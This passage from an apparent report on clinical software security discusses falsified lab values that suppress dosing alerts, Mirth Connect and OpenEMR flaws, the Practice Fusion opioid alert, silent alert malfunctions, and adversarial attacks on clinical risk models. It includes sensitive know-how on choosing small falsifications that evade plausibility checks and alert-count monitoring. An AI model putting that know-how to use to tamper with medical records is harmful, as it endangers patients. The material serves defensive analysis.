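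A fall in creatinine from 2.5 to 1.0 would be fairly easy to catch. The man's earlier results would probably be high, as would his urea, another waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. A plausibility check that compares new values with old ones could flag the drop. A creatinine of 2.3 would pass almost any such check, because a change of 0.2 is within normal day-to-day variation. A doctor who saw the 2.3 would still know that the man's kidneys were bad and might reduce the dose anyway, but the software would no longer prompt the doctor to do so.

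A false weight could also move the man's clearance across the limit. If the record gave his weight as 78 kg, his true creatinine of 2.5 would produce a clearance of 30.3, and the software would then calculate each dose from the false weight. Nurses enter weights by hand, and hospitals don't protect them as carefully as laboratory results. An attacker could also cause an underdose by falsely raising the creatinine in the record. A patient with healthy kidneys would then get half the dose needed, and the clot might grow.

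In each of these cases, the laboratory system would still hold the true value of 2.5 unless the attacker had changed it there too. Comparing the two systems would reveal a changed creatinine value, but someone would need a reason to compare them.

### Mirth Connect

An intruder who controls an interface engine is well placed to make such a change, because the engine routinely rewrites messages. Mirth Connect, made by the US company NextGen Healthcare, is one of the best-known engines. Hundreds of organisations in more than 40 countries use it, according to BankInfoSecurity's *NextGen Mirth Connect Flaws Expose Downstream System Logins*.

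Attackers have already broken into Mirth servers. NextGen patched a flaw in 2023, but the patch was incomplete and left a second flaw that let outsiders run code on the server without logging in. On 20 May 2024, about seven months after a full patch came out, CISA added the second flaw to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. A copy of the entry, thrunt.pages.dev's *NextGen Healthcare Mirth Connect Deserialization of Untrusted Data Vulnerability*, lists it as one that ransomware groups have used.

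Someone who can run code on an interface engine could alter results as they pass through. The ransomware groups' use of the flaw shows that criminals could reach these engines, but it is not evidence that anyone changed clinical data.

In September 2026, CISA disclosed three more flaws, which independent researcher Abhinav Agarwal had found using autonomous AI agents that followed a method he had published. The HIPAA Journal's *High Severity Vulnerabilities Identified in NextGen Healthcare Mirth Connect* gives their severity scores as 8.3, 8.2 and 7.5 out of 10. An attacker with a Mirth account can use the first to obtain the passwords Mirth stores for other systems and write files on the server. The other two require no account. Mirth processes messages through routes called channels, and an attacker who can send a message to a channel with certain settings can use these flaws to read files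 on the server or stall the channel.

CISA lists data theft and loss of service as the possible results, neither of which alters data. But an intruder could use stolen passwords to change laboratory results. An interface engine needs logins for the databases and clinical systems it connects, and the last open-source version of Mirth, 4.5.2, stores them unencrypted. "Export that and you have working logins for whatever is downstream," Agarwal told BankInfoSecurity. The potential harm depends on what each login allows. A login with write access to the results database would let an intruder change a result from 2.5 to 1.0 without altering a message.

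CISA had received no reports of exploitation when it published the advisory on 10 September. NextGen had released a corrected version, 4.7.2, on 5 August, but only as a commercial product, so organisations that still run the free version cannot download it for free. Some hospitals may not know they use Mirth. Agarwal, quoted in The HIPAA Journal, warns that other companies build the engine into their own products, where its name may not appear.

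CISA issued another advisory on Mirth Connect on 1 December 2026, according to *CISA ICS Advisory / ICS Medical Advisory* (2026), a notice in JVN, Japan's public database of software flaws. A hospital that updated in the autumn therefore has to check its version again.

### OpenEMR

Attackers moved much faster against OpenEMR, a free record and practice-management system that an estimated 100,000 medical providers use for more than 200 million patients. In November 2026, researchers and security companies published more than 100 flaws in it. One of the companies, VulnCheck, released its share of them on 8 and 13 November and set up decoy servers in seven countries, running real, unpatched copies of OpenEMR.

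*OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that the first attacks arrived on 9 November. By 27 November, the decoys had recorded 1,053 attacks on eight flaws, six of them new. The attacks came from only 12 internet addresses, and Baines, VulnCheck's chief technology officer, concludes that a few attackers were responsible, using purpose-built tools that AI may have written. The total therefore reflects their persistence more than the number of people attacking medical records.

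The attackers stole the decoys' database passwords and installed backdoors, including hidden web pages that let them run commands on the server later. One attacker took the database credentials and planted a test file in under four minutes. Another placed a working backdoor among OpenEMR's own files, where an administrator could easily overlook it, and returned about two and a half hours later to install more.

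Neither VulnCheck's account nor *Attackers move swiftly to exploit flaws in OpenEMR* (Starks, 2026) mentions any change to clinical data. According to Baines, the attackers aimed to steal credentials, plant backdoors and keep their access. More than half of the attacks targeted the database through a single flaw, and most of the rest tried to read or write files on the server. Only 37 attacks used flaws in the patient search or in the form for recording a visit, the two targets closest to clinical work.

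This evidence is limited because no patient's care depended on the decoys, so an attacker who looked around would have found no one to harm and little worth changing. OpenEMR uses the stolen credentials to read and write its own records. The attackers could probably have used them to falsify a creatinine result, but they apparently had other aims.

The OpenEMR project had already patched the flaws, but a clinic that relied on CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws to decide what to patch first would have had no warning. Baines found no OpenEMR flaws in the catalogue as of 30 November, although researchers have recorded more than 200 over the past decade. Starks quotes Baines's advice to update OpenEMR and reconsider exposing it to the internet.

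### Faster discovery of flaws

Agarwal's work on Mirth shows that one researcher with AI agents can find serious flaws in software that hospitals depend on. Large companies are doing the same on a bigger scale. Google's Gemini 4 Argon model found the critical flaw in hospital software through a programme in which the security company Wiz scans important public systems and fixes dangerous exposures for free. Earlier leading models had missed the flaw, according to *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026). Google has not said whether anyone has patched the unnamed software, so hospitals can't tell whether they are affected.

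Google first gave a group of vetted defenders a version of Argon without the usual restrictions on hacking. The aim, according to Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, was to help them find and fix flaws before attackers find them. Only about two weeks later, on 13 October 2026, Google released the model to the public at an introductory price of $2 per million input tokens (short pieces of text), as *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026) reports. Google says the public version has safeguards against misuse. Even if they work perfectly, attackers can use other capable models, including some that run on their own computers, where no company can monitor them.

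Attackers have already begun to use AI to find security flaws. A news summary on particlenews.pages.dev describes an intrusion in which they used a chatbot-style model to find a previously unknown flaw that let them bypass two-factor login. They planned to exploit it widely, but Google believes it may have prevented this by finding the flaw first. As far as public accounts show, the target was not a hospital.

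Google claims in a white paper that a security team using AI can now find as many flaws in hours, or even minutes, as a good team could find in months or years a year earlier. Google sells such tools and benefits from the comparison, but it is hard to dispute that finding flaws has become faster. More than 100 OpenEMR flaws became public in one month, about half of those catalogued in a decade, although that count alone does not prove that AI found them.

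Software makers should gain the most from faster discovery, because they have the source code and can search it before a product ships. When they fix a flaw, every customer who updates is protected from it. Attackers often have to work from outside, but they need only one flaw that still works on one server. Publishing a patch or an advisory also helps attackers by showing them where the flaw is, and in the OpenEMR case they needed a day to make use of it.

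Hospitals are worse off than the makers because they cannot install patches as fast as AI can find flaws. Attackers could still use Mirth's 2023 flaw seven months after the patch. If makers publish ten times as many fixes and hospitals install them at the old pace, hospitals will have more known, unpatched flaws, at least for a while. Faster discovery could therefore make many hospitals less safe for a few years, even as medical software becomes safer.

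AI will help less with the weakness in HL7 v2, which comes from a design choice made in the 1980s rather than a programming error that a vendor could patch. An administrator with a login to the interface engine, or a thief who has stolen one, can change a patient's creatinine result without exploiting a software flaw.

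## Changed alert rules and drug tables

Falsifying a creatinine result endangers one patient, but changing the rule that checks creatinine can affect every patient the rule covers while leaving every result in the record correct. The best-documented case of deliberate manipulation is Practice Fusion's opioid alert. Hospitals have also silenced their own alerts by accident, sometimes for years.

### How a rule is built

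A rule that warns about low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin might have the following parts. Who can edit them varies between hospitals.

| Part | In the digoxin rule | Who typically edits it | Effect of a wrong edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A doctor enters a digoxin order | The hospital's decision support analysts | The rule never runs, or runs too late |
| Conditions | Latest potassium is below 3.5 | The same analysts | The warning appears for too few or too many patients |
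| Drug codes | All digoxin products | Pharmacy staff and the drug database's supplier | The rule overlooks patients on the drug |
| Message | A sentence about the risk | Analysts, with advice from clinicians | The doctor gets wrong or slanted advice |
| Suggested orders | Potassium, and a repeat blood test | Analysts and pharmacists | One click orders the wrong treatment |

*Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record* (Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues, 2017) describes how the work is divided at Oregon Health & Science University, a 576-bed hospital that uses Epic. Hospital staff write and maintain reminders like this one, while outside companies supply the drug interaction tables. With a cloud-based EHR, the vendor may control all five parts for every customer.

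The drug codes are the easiest part to change without anyone noticing, because the person who changes them may never open the rule. The software compares the codes on the patient's medication list with a stored list called a value set, which hospitals often fill automatically from a commercial drug database. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes an alert that suggested treatment to help smokers quit but did not appear for patients who already took varenicline, a drug for that purpose. In 2021 a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes came on the market, the database added it, and the alert stopped appearing for smokers who used the spray. The hospital found out only because one of the researchers saw a Facebook advertisement for the spray.

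A single edit to an alert rule can affect many people. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) counted 51 million alert events in Mayo Clinic's hospitals over six months in 2023. These came from about 3,125 alert records, an average of about 16,000 events per record, although most of these alerts were passive or never appeared on a screen.

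### The Practice Fusion pain alert

Practice Fusion gave its cloud-based EHR to doctors' offices for free and made money partly by charging drug companies for alerts. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which the company admitted was true, describes Practice Fusion's dealings with a maker of extended-release opioids, highly addictive painkillers meant for severe, long-lasting pain. Prosecutors called the maker Pharma Co. X. Reuters identified it as Purdue Pharma, according to VTDigger, a Vermont news site.

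The two companies began talking in 2013. They considered a tool that would check whether patients were suitable for long-term opioids, including whether they had a history of substance abuse, but never built it. By 2015 doctors were prescribing lower doses because of public concern about opioids, and Practice Fusion offered its software as a way to counteract the decline in doses. An internal forecast predicted that an alert would bring the drug company 2,777 more patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in extra revenue. A manager told colleagues to leave the forecast out of the written proposal and explain it to the client in person.

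Under a contract that took effect in March 2016, the drug company agreed to pay $815,100 for work on the alert and $144,600 for an analysis of past records. The money came from its marketing department, whose staff also helped design the alert. The drug company's director of electronic marketing asked for a box for doctors to record that they had started an extended-release opioid. Practice Fusion's chief medical officer, who had no experience prescribing these drugs, approved a version that listed them as a treatment option.

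The alert went live on 6 July 2016 and had three stages. The first prompted the clinician to record a pain score from 0 to 10. The second suggested a longer questionnaire if the patient had scored 4 or more at least twice in three months or had a diagnosis of chronic pain. The third prompted the clinician for a treatment plan and displayed a menu of nine entries, including physical therapy, non-opioid painkillers, surgery and "Opioid Therapy", with extended-release drugs named in brackets after it.

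The menu did not rank these options, which was its main departure from accepted practice. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had published a guideline that March, and staff at both companies had read it. The guideline recommended non-opioid treatment over opioids for chronic pain. If doctors did start an opioid, it advised using a short-acting one first and reserving extended-release drugs for severe, continuous pain in patients who had already taken short-acting opioids daily for at least a week. The alert offered extended-release opioids to people with moderate pain who had never taken an opioid, and it could do so after only two unrelated injuries within three months. The companies had taken most of the menu from a medical journal article about opioid abuse, but they added opioids to the article's list of treatments and left out its advice on screening patients for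 addiction.

By the end of November 2016, the alert had appeared during 21 million visits by 7.5 million patients. Practice Fusion told the drug company that prescriptions were shifting from short-acting to extended-release opioids. In its figures, patients on the extended-release drugs were also the least likely to report that their pain had eased, although they may have started with the worst pain. A lawyer for the drug company expressed reservations and considered pausing the programme, but it continued until spring 2019, by which time the alert had appeared about 230 million times.

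Clinicians who received the alert prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. Doctors who treat more pain would see more of these alerts and prescribe more opioids, so this comparison alone can't show that the alert caused the difference. But Practice Fusion admitted that the alert led to additional prescriptions. The statement does not include the number of additional prescriptions or link any overdose to the alert.

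In January 2020 Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million, which the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* breaks down into about $26 million in criminal fines and forfeiture and $118.6 million in civil settlements. The civil settlements also covered claims that the company had dishonestly obtained government certification for its software and had made thirteen other deals with drug companies for alerts meant to increase the drug companies' sales. Practice Fusion did not admit those claims, and no court ruled on them. The criminal case was the first against an EHR vendor.

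### Why nobody had to break in

As the vendor, Practice Fusion could release the alert like any other update. Encryption and digital signatures would not have stopped it, because the alert really came from Practice Fusion and nobody needed to alter it in transit. Ordinary software testing would not have caught it either, because the alert did exactly what its designers intended.

Doctors were not well placed to spot the problem either, because the alert named no brand and every treatment it listed was a real one that suited some patients. The drug company had told Practice Fusion that it held 83% of the market for branded extended-release opioids, so it stood to gain from almost any growth in that market, even without its brand name in the alert. The contract also looked proper, as its terms required the project to follow national guidelines and not promote the company's products.

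The settlement therefore dealt with the content of alerts and who paid for them. Practice Fusion had to hire an independent organisation to review and approve every sponsored alert before release. According to the Department of Justice, prosecutors later accused the company of failing to comply with the agreement, which it denied, and in March 2022 it accepted a $200,000 fine and an eleven-week extension.

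An outsider would need an administrator's login, or control of a system that supplies the rule's data, to make a similar change. Nobody seems to have documented such an attack on a hospital's alert rules. A dishonest analyst or pharmacist might already have the necessary access.

### Alerts that went silent by accident

Accidental malfunctions are the best available evidence of how long a suppressed alert could go unnoticed. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated four of them at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston.

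One case involved an alert for amiodarone, a heart drug that can disturb the thyroid. The alert suggested a thyroid test for patients who had taken the drug for at least a year and had not been tested recently. In November 2009, someone changed the drug's internal code from 40 to 7099 but did not update the alert's rule. A researcher discovered the problem in February 2013, when he tried to demonstrate the alert and it did not appear. Staff fixed it the next day.

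The fault lasted more than three years because the alert failed so gradually. Patients already on amiodarone kept the old code, so their alerts still worked. New patients got the new code, but even a working alert would not have appeared for them until they had taken the drug for a year. After that, the number of alerts slowly fell as patients with the old code stopped the drug and new patients started it. Wright and colleagues estimate that the alert should have appeared 33,293 times during the fault but appeared only 23,519 times, so 9,774 alerts were missing. The number of patients affected is smaller, because one patient can set off the same alert repeatedly.

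The researchers then graphed all 201 active alerts and found a worse failure. A reminder to give two-year-olds the lead test that Massachusetts requires had not appeared for 850 days between 2009 and 2011. Someone had added conditions on sex and smoking status, apparently while meaning to edit another rule, and left their values blank. The software treated the blank conditions as false, so the reminder could never appear. It failed to appear an estimated 176,708 times. Similar reminders for children aged one, three and four kept working, which may have made the gap harder to notice.

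Staff were supposed to note every change in a separate database, but it contained none of the edits made to this rule since 2006. A fault in the automatic log also made it impossible to reconstruct the order and dates of the edits. The team had to restore old backup tapes to see earlier versions of the rule. If someone had sabotaged the reminder, the hospital would have struggled to find out who did it or when.

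Users reported unwanted alerts much faster. After a software upgrade, the record of a healthy two-month-old boy filled with reminders for mammograms and cervical smears, and users complained immediately.

To learn whether other hospitals had similar trouble, the team surveyed senior doctors in charge of clinical software and received 29 replies:

- 27 had experienced at least one malfunction, and 19 had them at least once a year;
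- 24 had learned of malfunctions from users, and only six from reviewing reports on how alerts performed;
- 18 had little or no confidence that their procedures would catch every malfunction before it reached users, and none had total confidence.

The respondents volunteered through a professional mailing list, so people with bad experiences may have been more likely to reply. Relying on users to report problems is still worrying, since they rarely report an alert they never saw.

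Other studies suggest malfunctions are a small but steady problem. Kassakian and colleagues confirmed four malfunctions in 8,300 alert-months (one alert active for one month), or about one a year for a hospital with 200 alerts. *A two-phase framework leveraging user feedback and systemic validation* (Zhao, Wang and Afra, 2025) found a malfunction rate below 2% over two years at 14 Canadian hospitals, with more malfunctions around EHR upgrades.

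### Counting how often each rule fires

A hospital can look for problems before anyone complains by having its software count how often each rule produces an alert. A sudden change in the count suggests that someone has altered the rule, its drug codes or something else it depends on.

The usual tool is a control chart, borrowed from factory quality control. The software calculates the average number of alerts a rule fires per week or month and sets limits three standard deviations above and below it. For such counts, the standard deviation is roughly the square root of the average. If the digoxin rule fires 100 times in an average month, the standard deviation is 10 and the limits are 70 and 130. A month with 60 alerts would prompt someone to investigate.

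Smaller changes need other tests. Kassakian and colleagues also flagged a rule if:

- two of three consecutive counts were more than two standard deviations from the average, on the same side;
- eight or more consecutive counts were on the same side of the average;
- six or more counts rose or fell steadily.

They applied this method to five years of records for 226 rules. One researcher looked at a graph for each rule and picked out 21 rules that seemed odd. Four had real malfunctions that neither users nor analysts had noticed, eight had innocent explanations, and the team could not explain the other nine. In one of the four, routine maintenance of the drug list had replaced the enoxaparin entry that the rule checked for. After that, the alert fired fewer than 10 times a month, down from about 60 to 100.

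Control charts worked for only 154 of the rules (68%), because the others lacked a long enough stable period to compare with. Among those 154, the charts flagged 18 of the 19 rules that had looked odd to the researcher, a sensitivity of 95%. They also flagged 44 others, so only 29% of the flagged rules were ones that had looked odd to the researcher.

These figures measure agreement with one expert's visual judgment, which is less useful than knowing how many malfunctions the charts can find. The charts flagged three of the four confirmed malfunctions. They were unusable for the fourth, a flu vaccination reminder that staff had forgotten to switch on for two winters, because of its seasonal pattern. The team did not investigate the 44 extra rules, so some of those flags may have been correct.

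Each flag also takes work to explain. At Mayo Clinic, an alert about infection precautions began firing much more often in April 2023, and Al Wahsh and colleagues found no error in its logic. The hospital had just ended universal masking for COVID-19. In Oregon, analysts' edits overwrote the earlier version of a rule, which helps explain why nine odd patterns remained unexplained. Kassakian and colleagues think most would have been easier to explain if someone had investigated them when they occurred.

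### What the counts miss

Rare alerts are hard to monitor this way. If a rule fires three times in an average month, the lower limit is below zero whether it is set at two or three standard deviations, so a month with no alerts doesn't cross it. If someone disabled the rule, the chart would flag it only after eight months without an alert. Warnings about unusual but deadly drug combinations are likely to be this rare.

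An attacker could also alter a rule while leaving its alert count almost unchanged. Exempting one patient from the digoxin rule would remove only a few of its 100 monthly alerts, well within normal variation. Editing the message or the suggested orders would remove none, so the rule could recommend ten times the right dose of potassium and still fire 100 times a month. Catching such an edit requires comparing the rule's current text with an approved copy, or having a second person approve the change before it goes live.

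A control chart can't detect bias that was in a rule from the start, because there is no unbiased period to compare with. The baseline for the Practice Fusion alert would have begun in July 2016 with the bias already present, so millions of opioid suggestions a month would have looked normal. Comparing the alert's menu with the CDC guideline could have revealed the problem in an afternoon. Practice Fusion did count its pain alerts, and it presented the totals to the drug company as results.

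## Small input changes that mislead risk scores

An attacker can suppress an alert by changing the patient's data, without changing any alert rule. The false creatinine of 2.3 suppressed an alert that relied on a fixed formula with a published limit. A risk model combines dozens of measurements, so an attacker has more values to choose from and may be able to change each one less. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly and deliberately to make a model give the wrong output. It leaves the model intact, whereas data poisoning corrupts what the model learns.

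Formally, let x be the patient's data, f(x) the model's score and t the threshold above which an alert appears. To suppress an alert, the attacker looks for the smallest change δ that satisfies two conditions:

f(x + δ) ≤ t, and x + δ lies within a set C of allowed values

The size of δ can be measured as the largest change to any one value or as the number of values changed. The set C keeps the data believable, for example by ruling out a heart rate of 400 or a pregnancy recorded for a male patient. To fabricate an alert, the attacker needs a score above t instead.

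In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internal workings and can calculate which inputs affect the score most. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit data and observe the output, so the attack usually takes many attempts.

### A lactate result of 3.3 instead of 3.5

Suppose a hospital predicts deterioration with an invented model that has only two inputs:

z = −6 + 0.03 × heart rate + 0.8 × lactate

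Lactate, measured in millimoles per litre, builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen. The model turns z into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^−z), and an alert appears when z exceeds 0, or a probability above 50%. For a patient with a heart rate of 110 and a lactate of 3.5, z is −6 + 3.3 + 2.8, or 0.1. The probability is 52.5%, so the alert appears.

Lowering the lactate by 0.125 brings z down to the threshold, and a slightly larger change takes it below. If the laboratory reports lactate to one decimal place, the attacker has to enter 3.3.

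| Heart rate | Lactate | z | Probability | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 3.5 (true value) | 0.10 | 52.5% | Yes |
| 110 | 3.4 | 0.02 | 50.5% | Yes |
| 110 | 3.3 | −0.06 | 48.5% | No |
| 106 | 3.5 | −0.02 | 49.5% | No |
| 109 | 3.4 | −0.01 | 49.8% | No |

In the last row, the attacker changes both inputs, so each needs only a small change. If a model has more inputs, an attacker can spread the change across more of them.

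Hiding a sicker patient from the alert requires a larger change. With a heart rate of 130 and a lactate of 6.0, z is 2.7 and the probability is 94%. The attacker would have to cut the lactate to 2.6, and a doctor who had seen the earlier results would probably question that. Small changes therefore mainly threaten patients near the threshold, where an ordinary measurement error could also affect whether the alert appears.

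### Numbers instead of pixels

Researchers first found adversarial examples in software that classifies images. An attacker can slightly change all of a digital image's many thousands of pixels without anyone seeing the difference. In *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (2026), changes of at most 2.1% to each pixel's intensity reduced a diagnostic image model's accuracy from 89.3% to 62.0%.

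Staff read a lactate result as a number, so an attacker can't hide a change to it in this way. Instead, the false number has to look ordinary and fit the patient's other results. Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks*, point out that changing many entries at once could give a record the signs of a disease the patient never had, so they looked for attacks that change only a few.

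Diagnosis and drug codes are even harder to change slightly, because an attacker has to add, remove or replace a whole code. Nayebi Kerdabadi, Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues (2024) note in *SurvAttack* that even closely related codes may not belong together. For example, type 1 and type 2 diabetes are neighbours in the classification but almost never appear in the same patient's record.

### Tests on intensive care models

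Sun and colleagues trained a neural network on 37,559 intensive care records to predict death in hospital. Each record covered 48 hours and included six vital signs and 13 laboratory values. The researchers then ran white-box attacks on the records of patients whose outcomes the network had predicted correctly.

Changing 3% of the entries, or about 27 of 912, could turn a prediction of survival into one of death for more than half of the patients. No entry moved by more than 15% of that measurement's range, and the average change was below 2%. The largest changes were not tiny, though. If recorded heart rates ran from 40 to 140, for instance, 15% of the range would be 15 beats a minute.

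Changing a prediction from death to survival was harder than the reverse, which is reassuring because such a change would hide a dying patient. Creatinine, sodium and lactate were the measurements most sensitive to this attack. The attacks also tended to alter recent values, so a hospital that can double-check only some results should start with the latest ones. Sun and colleagues intended their work to be used this way, to show clinicians which measurements a model depends on most.

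Evidence on sepsis models is thinner. In *ROAST*, Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2026) attacked a sepsis model by changing heart rates to between 120 and 140, and an intensive care mortality model by changing pacemaker rates to between 150 and 200. But they reported success rates only for a third model, which predicts glucose, so their study does not show how often a false heart rate would hide sepsis. The pacemaker attack looks easy to block, because the highest rate in the original data was 130 and an upper limit set there would reject every false value.

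These researchers attacked neural networks that they had trained themselves or taken from earlier research. Their results may not apply to Epic's sepsis model, which uses decision trees, whose scores jump when a value crosses a threshold and otherwise stay the same. The model also recalculates its scores frequently, so one falsified reading might suppress an alert only until the next true reading arrived.

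### False glucose readings

Attacks succeed most often against systems that recommend insulin. A sensor on the patient's body measures glucose about every five minutes and sends the readings to a phone app. A model predicts the glucose level 30 or 60 minutes ahead, and the app uses the prediction to suggest a dose. If the model predicts high glucose in a patient whose level is normal, the extra insulin could push the level dangerously low.

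Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2024), in *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems*, tested a black-box attack on data from six people with type 1 diabetes. They assumed the attacker could alter the sensor's readings on their way to the phone and could see, but not change, the patient's meals and insulin doses. Depending on the patient, the model wrongly predicted high glucose for 67% to 100% of normal readings during fasting and 44% to 98% after meals.

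These figures exaggerate the model's weakness. The attack replaced normal readings with values that count as high glucose, at least 125 milligrams per decilitre for fasting patients and at least 180 after meals. A model that receives a high reading and predicts high glucose is working correctly. The test mostly shows what happens when a system receives false sensor readings, and it shows much less about whether tiny changes can mislead a model. The danger to the patient is the same in either case, although Elnawawy and colleagues knew of no real attack on such a system.

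Some patients were much harder to attack than others. In a follow-up with 12 patients, *Learning from the Good Ones* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) found that the patients who were harder to attack tended to spend more of their time at normal glucose levels. When a patient's glucose often runs high, a false high reading looks like their other readings, so the patients with the least stable disease may also be the easiest to attack without detection.

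An attacker may not need access to a device. *GlucOS* (2024), a design for safer insulin delivery, considers an attacker who serves the patient a meal with a carefully chosen amount of carbohydrate. The sensor then reports a true reading, so no check on the data could find anything false.

### A questionnaire with medical limits

Liu (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems*, tried to keep false data medically plausible. Liu attacked a model that selects up to eight questions for a person, each based on the earlier answers, and then predicts whether the person will die within four years. The model's data came from 182,630 responses to a US health survey. The 50 possible inputs included age, smoking, past heart attacks and difficulty walking, but no laboratory values.

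Liu wrote 247 rules that the altered answers had to satisfy. Some limited single values, while others ruled out impossible combinations or sudden changes, such as a drop from obese to underweight. Liu then used six white-box methods to attack 1,000 cases that the model had classified correctly. The methods' average success rates ranged from 33% to 65%.

Those averages include very large changes. Liu scaled every answer to run from −1 to 1 and allowed changes of between 0.1 and 2.0, which is enough to move an answer from one end of the scale to the other. Even a change of 0.3 shifts age by about ten years. The success rates at 0.1, which were 18% to 37%, are a better guide to what small changes can do. Even these may be too high, because many of the questions have yes-or-no answers, which can't be changed slightly on a real form.

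The study also reports a 97.6% success rate in producing plausible examples, meaning that 41 of the 42 combinations of attack method and size passed the first check on the limits. No doctor reviewed the altered questionnaires in the test, so this rate does not show how many would have convinced one.

### Why not do something simpler?

Anyone who can change a lactate result from 3.5 to 3.3 can probably change it to 1.0 as well. The same access might let them delete an allergy or falsify the creatinine result used to set a drug dose, and neither requires any knowledge of a risk model. An attacker who wants to hurt one patient therefore usually has little reason to make small changes that mislead a risk score. Suppressing a sepsis alert is an unreliable way to cause harm, since a nurse may notice that the patient is ill and the model misses many cases anyway.

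Small changes make more sense for an attacker who has to avoid notice. A lactate of 3.3, like the false creatinine of 2.3, would look like normal variation. If an investigator later compared the record with the laboratory's copy, a difference of 0.2 might also pass for a correction or a rounding error.

Avoiding notice matters even more when the attacker alters many records. If someone lowered every lactate result in the hospital by 0.2, the invented model would stop alerting for patients with a z between 0 and 0.16. Most other patients' alerts would not change. The laboratory's quality checks would not detect the change if it happened after the results left the analyser.

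Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues tested an attack on this scale. They changed diagnosis and drug codes in the records of 3,549 patients to mislead four models that rank patients by how soon they are likely to develop acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. They measured the effect with the concordance index, the share of comparable patient pairs that a model orders correctly. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 0 means every pair is in the wrong order. The models scored between 0.62 and 0.71 before the attack and below 0.09 after it, so the least urgent patients had moved ahead of the most urgent.

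That result is close to a worst case. The attackers knew the patients' true outcomes, could query the models freely and could edit every record. Most of the damage came from swapping patients who developed kidney injury with patients who had no recorded injury. Among those who did develop it, two of the models had scored only 0.55 before the attack, and they fell to 0.46 and 0.41.

The objection fails for financial fraud, because the person who enters the data is supposed to have access. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues made this argument in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, a 2019 paper in *Science* that brought the idea to a wide medical audience. Hospitals and doctors already choose billing codes with payment in mind, and insurers use software to help decide which claims to pay, so providers have a reason to learn which combinations of codes a model will approve. Each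 code may be defensible on its own, so careful billing can gradually become fraud without anyone breaking into a computer.

*MedAttacker* (Ye, Luo and colleagues, 2021) tested black-box attacks on models that used insurance claims to predict heart failure, kidney disease and dementia rather than payment. The attacks changed at most five diagnosis codes per patient, replacing each with another from the same category. The average record held more than 160 codes. In one example, three replacements lowered a patient's heart failure score from 0.70 to 0.33.

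Such successes were uncommon. The attack changed the prediction for 12% to 15% of patients on average, compared with about 1% for random replacements. An attacker trying to mislead the model about one particular patient would probably fail, but a company that submits thousands of claims could still profit because it needs only some of its attempts to work.

### Adversarial training

The best-known defence is adversarial training. While the model is learning, its developers repeatedly attack it and teach it the correct answer for the altered data. In mathematical terms, they choose the model's parameters θ to minimise the average of

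max L(f(x + δ; θ), y), taken over all allowed changes δ

Here y is the true outcome and L measures the model's error. Ordinary training minimises this error on the original data, whereas adversarial training minimises it after the worst allowed change to the inputs.

The standard measurements come from photographs. Madry, Makelov and colleagues reported in *Towards deep learning models resistant to adversarial attacks* (2018) that the method raised a model's accuracy under a strong attack from about 4% to 46%, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered photographs from 95% to 87%. Elnawawy and colleagues (2026) note that such defences often reduce performance on ordinary data, but they did not measure the loss for a risk model. Comparable figures for hospital models are hard to find, so a hospital can't assume that its models would gain and lose accuracy by similar amounts.

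In the invented lactate model, protecting against small input changes leads to more false alerts. To withstand a lactate result that is 0.2 too low, the model would have to alert whenever z exceeds −0.16 instead of 0. The patient whose lactate someone changed from 3.5 to 3.3 would then get an alert, but so would every patient with a true z between −0.16 and 0, such as one with a heart rate of 110 and a real lactate of 3.2. An attacker could still avoid the alert by entering 3.1 instead of 3.3. Since most sepsis alerts are already false, this protection is probably not worth the additional false alerts.

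Choosing a different type of model is not a dependable substitute. Ye and colleagues recommend transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, because their attack succeeded against one in fewer than 5% of cases for heart failure and dementia. But it succeeded in 13% of cases for kidney disease.

### Limits on inputs and doses

Limits on inputs, such as the plausibility check that could flag a sudden fall in creatinine, take fewer resources and don't change the model. Software can also ask for a repeat measurement when two results are inconsistent. Neither check can stop a change from 3.5 to 3.3, because limits tight enough to catch such a small change would also reject many genuine results. Liu's attacks still worked with 247 rules in place.

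A more flexible version is an anomaly detector, a second model that learns what normal data looks like and flags unusual inputs before they reach the risk model. In *ROAST*, Elnawawy and colleagues trained detectors only on data from the patients who were hardest to attack, plus some examples of attacks. Compared with training on normal data from all patients, this raised recall, the share of altered inputs that the detectors caught, by an average of 16% in black-box tests and 4% in white-box tests. Across a wider set of attacks and detectors, recall for the most vulnerable patients rose from 65% to 71%, so the detectors still missed almost three in ten altered inputs for those patients.

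False alarms depended heavily on the detector. With the new training, correct flags fell from 60% to 39% of one detector's total in a white-box test. Another detector's flags stayed more than 99.9% correct, but the new training only shortened its training time and did not help it catch more attacks in that test.

Real tampering would be far rarer than in these tests, which makes false alarms a bigger problem. Suppose one reading in 10,000 is false, and a detector catches 71% of false readings but also flags 1% of genuine ones. In a million readings, it would flag 71 of the 100 false ones and 9,999 genuine ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be right. The researchers assumed the attacker did not know about the detector, and they expect that an attacker who did could evade it more often.

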